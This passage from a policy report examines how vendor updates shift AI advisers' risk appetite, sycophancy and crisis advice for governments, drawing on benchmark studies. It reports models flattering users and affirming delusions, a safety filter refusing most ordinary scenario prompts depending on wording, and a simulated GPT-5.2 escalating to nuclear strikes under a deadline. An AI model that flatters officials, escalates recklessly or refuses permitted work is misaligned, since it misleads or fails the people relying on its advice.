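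OpenAI's smaller models changed more, and in both directions. The certainty equivalent of the "mini" model rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, which took it from cautious to slightly risk-seeking. The even smaller "nano" model became more cautious, with its certainty equivalent falling from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of neutral. Because the serving layer can route questions between sizes, a user may not know which size produced an answer.

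Newer models seem to have become risk-neutral by relying more on the simple rule of picking the option with the higher expected value. Older models could usually calculate expected values too, but they more often departed from the rule because of the circumstances. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with realistic scenarios about medicine, farming, public transport and other matters, and with variations on the token game. The circumstances shifted GPT-4o's choices in ten of these conditions and GPT-5.6's in only one. Among answers that picked the option with the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6.

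A ministry might welcome an adviser that gives the same advice when a question is reworded, but Mikaelson and colleagues also found that legal or moral constraints in the scenarios had strikingly little effect on the advice of GPT-5.6 and several rivals. If a minister asks whether to gamble with a disaster fund, for example, the advice should take into account that the law requires the fund to pay out next year. GPT-4o was more likely to consider such a fact, and an official used to that might not notice when a later version stopped doing so.

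The one condition that still changed GPT-5.6's answers was a choice of investments for a teachers' pension fund. Claude Opus 5's answer to the same question shows what the simple rule leaves out. In one version, the fund could take a guaranteed return of 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Opus 5 chose the 6% while acknowledging that the gamble had the higher average. It argued that the fund owes fixed pensions and that retired teachers could not easily make up a shortfall.

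Newer models do not all converge on risk neutrality. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, far more than the other leading models. In the token game, it was more cautious when playing for a human (a certainty equivalent of 7.98) than for itself (9.10), while GPT-5.6's certainty equivalent was 9.50 in both cases. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 were also more cautious than their predecessors when the gamble was presented without a scenario.

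Opus 5 was the least stable of the four leading models examined for stability. Across repeats of the same question, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, against 0.034 or less for the others. Swapping the order of the gamble and the sure amount changed its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens. Showing the eleven offers together rather than separately changed it by 1.46, nearly as much as the move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1. (One sentence in the paper describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but the figures measure spread, so a larger number means less stable.) An official who rearranged a question to Opus 5 could easily mistake the resulting change in its answer for the effect of an update.

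Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 requests. In the same tests, its successor, Opus 5.5, refused 33% of requests in the scenarios about people and 70% in those about AI systems, so many that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about how much independence an AI should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first.

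The details Mikaelson and colleagues report suggest that these refusals were a reaction to wording, although the paper at one point describes them as more extreme risk aversion. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason. A cautious adviser recommends the safe option, and its caution shouldn't depend on which option comes first. For a government, the result is closer to losing the advice than to getting advice with a different risk appetite, and the government can at least see that it has happened.

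### When the gamble can lose

The worst outcome of a gamble in the token game was winning nothing, whereas the escort in the tanker case could cost $80 million. People often treat a possible loss quite differently from a missed gain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, tested four older OpenAI models on a game that included losses. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each played 30 sessions of 90 choices, with instructions to win as many points as possible.

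The researchers used the choices to estimate each model's *loss aversion*, which is how much more heavily it weighs a loss than a gain of the same size. Leaving out some refinements, they valued an even gamble as:

value = ½ × gain − ½ × λ × loss

Here λ (lambda) is the degree of loss aversion. Take a coin toss that wins 10 points or loses 8. If λ is 2, the toss is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and the model should decline it. If λ is 1, so that losses and gains count equally, the same toss is worth 5 − 4 = +1, and the model should accept it.

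Loss aversion fell across the versions. GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse than the 747 people who played the original game, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss-averse as people, and GPT-4.1 gave losses the same weight as gains or slightly less. The newer models also gambled more often, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did. Ordinary risk aversion, a dislike of uncertainty even when nothing can be lost, is a separate term in the formula and did not change significantly.

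GPT-4.1 is the boldest model in Wang and colleagues' study but a cautious one in the Rethink Priorities study, where later models were bolder. The two results are compatible and suggest that OpenAI's main models grew more willing to gamble over several generations. But Wang and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4.1, so we can't tell from their study how current models treat losses. This is a serious gap for anyone advising a government, because most decisions in a crisis are about possible losses.

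### Sycophancy

Sycophancy has risen as well as fallen, sometimes very quickly. The sharpest change on record happened under a single name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI offers for the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested it in early October 2025 in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model played the user, who might believe in a vaccine conspiracy, show signs of mania or be developing a pseudo-scientific theory.

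GPT-5 graded each reply for four kinds of helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful kinds, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. Kirgis and colleagues compared the grades with those from SpiralBench, a test that had used the same 14 opening prompts on the same alias in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similarly large margin.

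Different people ran the two tests, so a difference in set-up could explain part of the change. But both tests also covered the equivalent alias for GPT-4o, and its results were about the same in August and October, which makes a change at OpenAI the more likely cause. Because the change was an improvement, a ministry that had tested the alias in August and rejected it would have been wrong by October. A change for the worse could leave a ministry using an alias it should no longer approve.

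Conversations about delusions differ greatly from questions about tariffs, but a person with a bad theory and a minister with a bad plan both need an adviser that pushes back. It is unknown how far a change in how readily a model pushes back in one setting predicts a change in the other.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested the ChatGPT website by having research assistants copy messages back and forth and grade the replies. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour there as GPT-5. Users complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but the new model was probably the safer adviser, though it still flattered the user nearly once per turn. GPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the website, even though OpenAI presents the two as the same model. A ministry that tests through the interface therefore can't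 assume that its minister gets the same advice on a phone.

Google's Gemini became more sycophantic and then recovered. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations with 350 prompts that invited agreement, for example by claiming expertise in support of a false statement or by demanding praise. A Gemini model scored the answers from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5. When the models had no instruction against sycophancy, their average score rose from 1.90 in the Gemini 2.0 generation to 2.64 in Gemini 2.5.

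In that generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash, so a government that paid for the larger model got more flattery. Gemini 3.0 only brought sycophancy back to its earlier level. Its best model scored 1.42 across all the test conditions, compared with 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Someone who compared only the oldest and newest models would have missed the increase in between.

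A short instruction made a bigger difference than the change of generation. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt telling the model to put truth ahead of agreement lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. A more elaborate version, which made the model work through several steps before answering, helped less. A ministry that writes its own system prompt can use this finding, but a vendor could also make an adviser a good deal more sycophantic by deleting a few sentences.

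The exact scores deserve some caution because Keough worked alone and the main judge, a Gemini model, was also one of the models under test. Keough reports that he and three members of his family were among the people who checked its scores. A judge from another vendor, DeepSeek, largely agreed with the Gemini judge but scored the answers somewhat lower. The rise and fall between generations is large enough to be believable, but the difference between 1.42 and 1.43 is too small to be meaningful.

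Sycophancy can also change in kind. Zou, who worked on the 2023 comparison of GPT versions, has since studied whether published findings about AI models stay true. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding to estimate how much of the original effect was left by the end of that period, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

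Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held for newer models. These models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but their tendency to praise whatever the user said they liked was stronger than in the original paper. A newer model is therefore more likely to stick to the right figure for the cost of a bridge when a minister disputes it, but also more likely to praise a draft speech because the minister has said she likes it.

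That combination could mislead a ministry that tests only whether its adviser gives way under pressure. Newer versions would pass and look less sycophantic, while their judgement of the minister's own plans got worse. But the trend is an average over eight developers' models, and Queen and Zou note that an effect can expire overall while staying strong in particular models. A government therefore can't use the trend to predict what the next update to its own adviser will do.

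### Advice in a crisis

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what current models recommend in a crisis, but it compares models from different vendors rather than versions of the same model. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by filling in the names of real countries and sometimes adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

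About half the scenarios were about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. The options were no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat and the use of nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers chose the threat, and fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons.

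If a government switched from ERNIE to GLM, its adviser would recommend nuclear options almost three times as often on these questions. A government can be forced to switch when a vendor withdraws a model or a president bans one. Models good enough to be on the market can differ this much, so a model's capability does not determine its advice on escalation. An update from one vendor could in principle change the advice just as much, but the benchmark does not show that any update has done so. The gap of 15 percentage points between two vendors is neither an estimate of the gap between two versions nor an upper limit on it.

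The repeated runs are just as important for judging an update. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. DeepSeek's answers were mixed in this way on 42% of prompts and Gemini's on 13%. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time, which may account for a little of the disagreement, but an option's position in the list had only a slight effect on the models' choices.

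In the tanker case, the update explained the difference in advice. But if the two cabinets had asked one of these models about a nuclear crisis, they could have received different advice on the same afternoon without any update. Whether two answers match is therefore poor evidence of whether the vendor has changed anything.

A model's advice on escalation is also a poor guide to its advice on other subjects. Gemini chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but it was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9%. On arms control, it declined to cooperate 69% of the time. An update could make a model less likely to recommend escalation in a crisis but also less likely to recommend cooperation in negotiations, and a single score for hawkishness would not show both changes.

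*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from much of the same team, tested seven older models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory of them, and in the 2026 benchmark Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model that most often chose not to escalate. These rankings can't show how far Gemini itself moved, because the scenarios, options and rival models also changed. The team kept most of its 2025 questions private so that it could run them again on newer models, which would be a proper comparison.

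In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting more than 300 turns. He noticed strong similarities to how earlier models from the same vendors had behaved in a simpler game about cooperation and betrayal. This suggests that some of a vendor's style survives from one generation to the next, but it is an impression from two different games and is not evidence about any particular update.

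None of these studies tested successive versions of one model on the same crisis scenarios, so they don't show how far an update moves advice on the use of force. Such a test would be fairly easy to do. Jensen and colleagues have published their 2026 scenarios, prompts and answers, and Payne has published the code for his simulation. Anyone with access to GPT-5.2 and a later OpenAI model could ask both the same questions, repeating each one often enough to tell a difference between the models from the variation between runs.

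### Whether gambles predict advice on force

Until somebody does that experiment, the best measurements of how updates change risk appetite come from games with tokens and points. These measurements may be relevant because sending an escort is a gamble, which a risk-neutral model is more likely to recommend than a cautious one. An update that changes how a model weighs risk could therefore change its advice on force.

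But the odds in a real crisis are rarely known. The token game gives the chance as 50%, so a model can calculate the answer. In a real strait, the adviser has to estimate the chance that the coastguard will open fire, and a model that follows the expected-value rule perfectly can still make estimates that are far too optimistic. All of the gambles in the Rethink Priorities study had even odds, so it didn't test small chances of catastrophe, the kind of risk that matters most in a nuclear crisis. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does in more realistic and dangerous situations.

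The researchers' own results give a further reason for doubt. In some scenarios, the prompt stated what would follow from a bad result, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Models that were cautious in those cases stayed cautious however the researchers reworded the question. In other scenarios, the prompt didn't say how bad a low result would be, and small changes in wording moved the answers several times as much. Decisions about force usually resemble the second kind, because people disagree about how much damage a retreat or a lost ship would do.

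In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker, where a player must guess what opponents hold and how they will react. Each model had a recognisable style that lasted from session to session and mostly held when its opponents changed. So models seem to have lasting tendencies in contests that the token game doesn't reveal. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 both gave almost perfectly risk-neutral answers about tokens, but in poker DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of three cautious models that played only about 18% to 23% of their hands, while GPT-5.6's close relative GPT-5.4 played about 45%.

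Time pressure can change a model's behavior even more. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. It was passive when it had plenty of time, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. The number of games is small, and winning a simulated crisis isn't the same as giving good advice. Still, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, which were both close to risk-neutral in the token game. Their certainty equivalents, 9.29 and 9.49, would not have led anyone to expect a deadline to change GPT-5.2's play so much.

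The name of the country also matters. In the nuclear benchmark, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different doctrines and the models often cited them. An update could change how a model treats a particular country without affecting its choices about tokens.

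A gambling test is therefore more useful when it detects a change than when it doesn't. If a model's certainty equivalent jumps after an update, the way it weighs risks has changed, and its advice on force is worth checking again. A certainty equivalent that stays at 9.5 shows only that the model does the same arithmetic as before, and its advice on force may still have changed.

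## What a shared shift does when many governments use the same model

When one update makes a model bolder or more flattering, the advice changes for every government that uses the new version. This is a *shared shift*, and it can move governments in different directions. A bolder model pushes all of them towards riskier choices, but a more flattering one pushes each government towards whatever its own leader already thinks.

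### Same direction or opposite directions

Suppose two prime ministers ask the same model how forcefully to respond to a blockade, on a scale from 0 (give in) to 100 (all-out force). The evidence supports 50. One leader is inclined towards 30 and the other towards 80, and both mention it when they ask. A simple formula for the advice, with invented numbers, is:

advice = (1 − s) × evidence + s × leader's view

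The model's sycophancy, s, ranges from 0, where it ignores the leader's view, to 1, where it only repeats that view. With s at 0.2, the cautious leader's advice is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46, and the forceful leader's is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56. The table shows how two updates would change these answers. One raises the model's risk appetite, which in this example adds 8 points to every leader's advice, and the other raises s to 0.5.

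| Version | Advice to the leader at 30 | Advice to the leader at 80 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 46 | 56 | 10 |
| After a rise in risk appetite | 54 | 64 | 10 |
| After a rise in sycophancy | 40 | 65 | 25 |

Allies would probably notice the rise in sycophancy but not the rise in risk appetite. If two allies' advisers both became bolder, the allies would agree as much as before and find that reassuring. They would start to argue if their advisers became more sycophantic, because each would have a well-written analysis supporting its own position. The dispute might then lead somebody to compare the two analyses.

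Sycophancy drives leaders apart only if they already lean different ways. If both lean towards 80, the sycophantic update raises the advice from 56 to 65 for both, just as a rise in risk appetite might. Leaders often lean the same way in a crisis, for instance when an attack has angered the public in several countries at once. So the direction of the push depends partly on the users, and a vendor that tests its update on neutral questions won't detect the push.

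Even after the sycophantic update, the two answers (40 and 65) are closer together than the leaders' own views (30 and 80). A leader who gives some weight to a fairly sycophantic adviser still moves towards the evidence, but less than before the update.

### Ten governments and one vendor

Shared shifts also make it more likely that many governments get extreme advice together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten governments face the same crisis and consult the same model. Each has a 20% chance of getting advice to escalate. If p is each government's chance, the chance that at least eight of the ten get that advice is:

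45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

Suppose each of ten governments independently has a 0.2 chance of being advised to escalate. The chance that at least eight of them get that advice is about 0.00008, or 1 in 13,000. If an update raises each government's chance to 0.35, that rises to about 0.0048, or 1 in 200. The update less than doubles each government's chance, but it makes near-unanimous advice to escalate about sixty times as likely.

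Suppose an update of this kind has a 10% chance of happening before the crisis. If all ten governments share a vendor, the chance that eight or more get advice to escalate is 0.9 × 0.00008 + 0.1 × 0.0048, or about 0.00055. If they use ten separate vendors, each with its own 10% chance of such an update, each government's chance of getting that advice is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.215, and by the same formula the chance that eight or more get it is about 0.00013. Sharing a vendor therefore makes it about four times as likely that eight or more governments are advised to escalate, even though the average number is 2.15 in both cases.

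A sycophantic update would be more likely to split the alliance than to push nearly all of it toward escalation. If it raised the chance of advice to escalate to 35% for five hawkish governments and lowered it to 5% for five cautious ones, the probability that eight or more would get that advice would be only about 0.000008, a tenth of the original figure.

These sums rest on several assumptions:

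- All ten governments ask the same question once.
- Every government has the same chance of getting the advice, except in the sycophancy example.
- Once the version is fixed, one government's answer tells us nothing about another's.
- Separate vendors' updates are unrelated.

The assumption that separate vendors are independent is the weakest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Ten vendors are therefore not fully independent, and the advantage of using separate ones is probably less than fourfold. It is also hard to say how much agreement is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one includes. Ten good advisers with the same facts ought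 to agree fairly often, so the agreement between one model's answers before the update is a better baseline than chance.

Pooling advice doesn't remove a shared error. Suppose ten allies average their advisers' estimates of the chance that a blockade will collapse. If each estimate is typically off by 10 points for unrelated reasons, the errors partly cancel and the average is typically off by about 3. But if an update has raised every estimate by 8 points, the average is also 8 points too high, however many allies take part.

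Researchers call shared reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Governments could easily end up worse off in this way, since each has good reason to buy the best model on the market. Chatbots' answers vary from run to run, so *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes too strong a claim for them when it describes a shared model's errors as perfectly correlated. The calculations above don't assume perfect correlation.

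Not everyone accepts that monoculture is bad. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about fields such as hiring and lending, rejects the quick comparison with a farm that plants a single crop. It questions whether shared algorithms make the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, but finds the objection about lost information more compelling. That objection is the one that matters for an alliance, because ten governments that consult one model have less to learn from one another's conclusions than ten that worked separately.

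### What rivals lose

Rival governments rely on knowing each other's habits. A government that has watched a neighbour make threats for years without acting on them will treat the next threat calmly, and it will be badly wrong if the neighbour's habits have changed.

This happened repeatedly in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns. On the final turn, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and a simulated accident then escalated it to all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

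In these games, a deadline rather than an update changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. But an update could cause the same mistake that its opponents made. They had studied a long and accurate record of its behaviour that no longer predicted what it would do. Gemini had noted in another game that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast a threat rather than an attack.

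Suppose two rival governments use the same model, and an update moves its advice to both from 50 to 60 on the scale of forcefulness. Each expects the other to act at 50 and sees it act at 60. Neither thinks its own behaviour has changed, because its staff see only the new answer, which seems reasonable. Each will probably conclude that the other has hardened its policy, when the update caused the change, and may respond by going further. Neither can still rely on the other's past behaviour to predict what it will do.

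If only one of two rival governments has updated its model, its moves will surprise the other. The surprised government's analysts will look for a political reason, such as a new defence minister or an approaching election, and they may well find one. Meanwhile, the government with the new version sees its rival react angrily to a move that seemed normal.

Rivals that share a model could in principle predict each other by asking their own copy the question the other side faces. Once only one of them has the new version, this method gives the wrong answer, and nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake. Payne's games also show the risk of an AI adviser treating a rival as a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, but the habit was deliberate.

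Payne's simulation included random accidents that made a move more aggressive than the player had chosen. Only the player responsible knew it was an accident, and that player could try to explain it to others. A government that doesn't know its model was updated can't explain that the update changed the advice it received.

A government that does know its AI adviser has changed would struggle to prove it to a rival. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with the missiles covered by a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can do the same for an AI model's behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in *confidence-building measures*, in which states share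 information instead of accepting limits. Telling a rival that one's adviser has changed could be such a measure, but the rival would have to trust the claim.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Flattery is especially dangerous when both sides of a dispute receive it. War puzzles theorists because both sides could usually avoid its costs by settling on terms that reflect their relative strength. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, which models overconfidence in war, discusses the long-standing explanation that people and states tend to overestimate their chances.

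An example with invented numbers shows how this can prevent a settlement. Two governments dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting. If both put their chance of winning at 50%, each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from a war, so both would accept any split that gives each side at least 35. If a flattering adviser persuades both that their chance is 70%, each expects 70 − 15 = 55. They can't both get 55 out of 100, so no split satisfies both, even though neither has become stronger.

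Many officials are overconfident before they consult a chatbot. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. These were quick survey answers rather than considered assessments, and two minutes of training improved them significantly. A frank chatbot could correct some of this overconfidence, but an update that made it more flattering would remove that correction.

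In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how agreement produces false confidence. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot can seem to confirm that guess by offering 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules and so cannot show which one is right.

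Only 5.9% of the people who used ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. Among people who instead got random sets of even numbers, chosen without regard to their guesses, 29.5% found the rule, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating, which may have affected the comparison, but the difference is very large.

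Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that a perfectly rational person would be misled in the same way. Someone who assumes that the examples are a fair sample will count each one as new evidence, even though the chatbot chose it to fit their guess. Each person becomes surer of their initial guess, but across many such people, belief in the correct rule doesn't increase. A minister would be in the same position if they asked for precedents for a naval escort and heard only about the ones that worked.

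Flattery can also leave people less willing to make peace. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot were afterwards more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a more neutral one. A leader who feels entirely in the right is also less likely to make the first concession, although a naval blockade is very different from a quarrel between friends.

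*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most direct test of the opposite-direction model, and few researchers expected its result. About 1,500 Americans each faced a series of decisions from a set of thirty, including how to invest money and whether to cooperate with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a typical chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots' system prompts differed only in that the sycophantic one's included an instruction to help participants feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it.

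The typical chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was leaning towards. It still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when people decided alone. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and this effect almost disappeared. Even that version didn't push people further apart than they would have been without any advice. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted that the typical chatbot would drive people apart.

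This fits the formula fairly well. A more sycophantic version leaves two leaders further apart than the previous version did, but it can still leave them closer together than their own instincts would. A government that relies on a moderating adviser therefore loses some of that moderation when an update makes the adviser more sycophantic, even if the new version is no worse than having no adviser.

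The typical chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a right answer and more certain of their answers. The more sycophantic one improved accuracy by less, though the difference was not always significant, and raised certainty by more. So a cabinet might not notice that its advice had got worse, because its members would feel surer than before.

Conlon and Schwardmann also give reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Their sycophantic version was much more sycophantic than the 54 other models they checked, so most updates should have smaller effects. Those models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which gives vendors some reason not to make their models that sycophantic.

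Users don't necessarily reward frankness either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with chatbots with four different personas, and rated the objective one as less respectful than the other three. Their confidence rose on average, by amounts that did not differ significantly between personas. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, but the evidence for an overall difference was borderline after a statistical correction. An update that made an adviser more objective might therefore bring complaints from the ministers it was helping.

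### Why shared shifts may matter less

Advice from a model usually passes through people before it becomes policy, and training may help those people resist it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were less prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But identifying a target has a right answer, and nobody can check in the same way whether an adviser is too willing to take risks.

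Discussion among ministers is not a reliable safeguard either. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as susceptible as individuals to biases that favour aggressive policies, such as taking more risks to avoid a loss. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea". Officials who check a recommendation with the same model provide even less protection. AlgorithmWatch warns that their apparent consensus may only be similar answers to similar prompts.

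Historical evidence also suggests that advice matters even when a leader has the final word. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) studied records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers estimated how hawkish each adviser was from biographical details, and gave more weight to those who spoke more. Moving from the least to the most hawkish set of advisers more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions in a meeting, from 0.125 to 0.406. The president's own hawkishness showed no systematic effect, although the sample had only eight presidents. These advisers were human, and an update is unlikely to turn the most dovish adviser into the most hawkish. Still, if human advisers' views mattered this much, a leader's trusted chatbot probably has some influence too.

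A second reason for doubt is that run-to-run noise can be larger than the shift. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small Mistral model play eight countries in a 14-day war game. With no change to the model, a country's average escalation score ranged from about 1 to 12 between runs. For one government asking one question, such noise may well matter more than an update, which changes the advice in only 15 out of 100 cases in the ten-government example. But noise affects each government separately and mostly cancels across many decisions, while with the update the expected number of governments advised to escalate rises from 2 to 3.5.

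Governments can reduce the noise by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. This makes the advice they get more consistent, but it also makes them more likely to switch together when an update changes which answer is most common. It would help in the ten-government example, because advice to escalate is the minority answer both before and after the update. If an update instead raised the chance of that advice from 45% to 60%, the most common answer would change for nearly all of them at once.

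Users can also partly control the size of a shift. Elbaum and Panter reduced the average escalation score by 57% by telling the model to think about how to de-escalate before it acted. Lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, reduced the score by up to 48%. They tested one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to the models governments use. If they do, a ministry's own prompt could affect the model's advice more than many updates would, but a vendor could also make a model more aggressive by raising the temperature, without changing its weights.

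An update can also push some governments more than others. In the 2025 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, three of the seven models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain in scenarios with two options, but none did so for China, India or Russia. If models treat countries this differently, an update could make one side of a dispute bolder without changing the advice the other side gets, even if both use the new version.

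Updates also reach secure networks later than public apps, which reduces the chance that all the governments shift together. If only five of the ten governments have the update, the chance that eight or more get advice to escalate is about 0.0007, a seventh of the chance when all ten have it. But during the delay, allies and rivals are using different versions, which leads to misunderstandings.

A shared vendor spreads corrections as quickly as faults. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o, one decision restored the previous version for everyone in about a day. If ten separate vendors had had the same fault, each would have had to find and fix it. In the ten-government calculation, an update that lowered each government's chance of being advised to escalate from 35% to 20% would make near-unanimous advice to escalate about sixty times less likely. If most updates are improvements, governments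 may get better advice on average by sharing a good vendor. But they would still face a greater risk that many of them get bad advice in the same week, and ten governments that escalate together can do far more damage than ten that do so in different years.

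## Pinning a version, and what pinning does not hold still

A government can avoid receiving a vendor's updates automatically through *version pinning*, which means choosing a fixed snapshot of a model or holding the weights itself. If both cabinets in the tanker case had pinned the same snapshot, the one that asked on Wednesday would have used the same model as the one that asked on Monday. But a pin usually fixes only the weights, and the vendor can still change much of the software around them.

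### How to pin under each way of access

An official using a consumer app can hardly pin a version. They can at most choose a named model and a reasoning level from the menu instead of letting the software choose. The weights can still change under the same name, as they did several times when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. OpenAI has also told users that it will keep adjusting how long its models think at each reasoning level.

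Models also leave the app long before they leave the programming interface. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, but developers can call it until April 2027. Business customers sometimes get a little longer than the public. They could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that organisations build within ChatGPT, until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after it left the main app. A leader who wants a stable adviser on a phone therefore needs a tool that the government's own staff have built on the programming interface.

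Pinning through a programming interface is quick, and a developer can do most of it in an afternoon:

1. Find the model's exact name in the vendor's documentation and check whether it is a snapshot or an alias.
2. Put the snapshot's name in one place in the tool's settings, so that no other part of the software still calls an alias.
3. Set the amount of reasoning and every other available option explicitly, because the vendor can change a default.
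4. Keep the system prompt in the government's own code. OpenAI used to store prompts on its servers for developers, but it scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026 and told them to move the text into their own applications.
5. Record the retirement date and name the person who will test a replacement. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so the tool can warn its owners automatically.

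The first step is harder than it sounds because a model's name no longer reliably shows whether its version is fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot although it has no date, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation and says it is a common misconception that the new names lead to the latest version.

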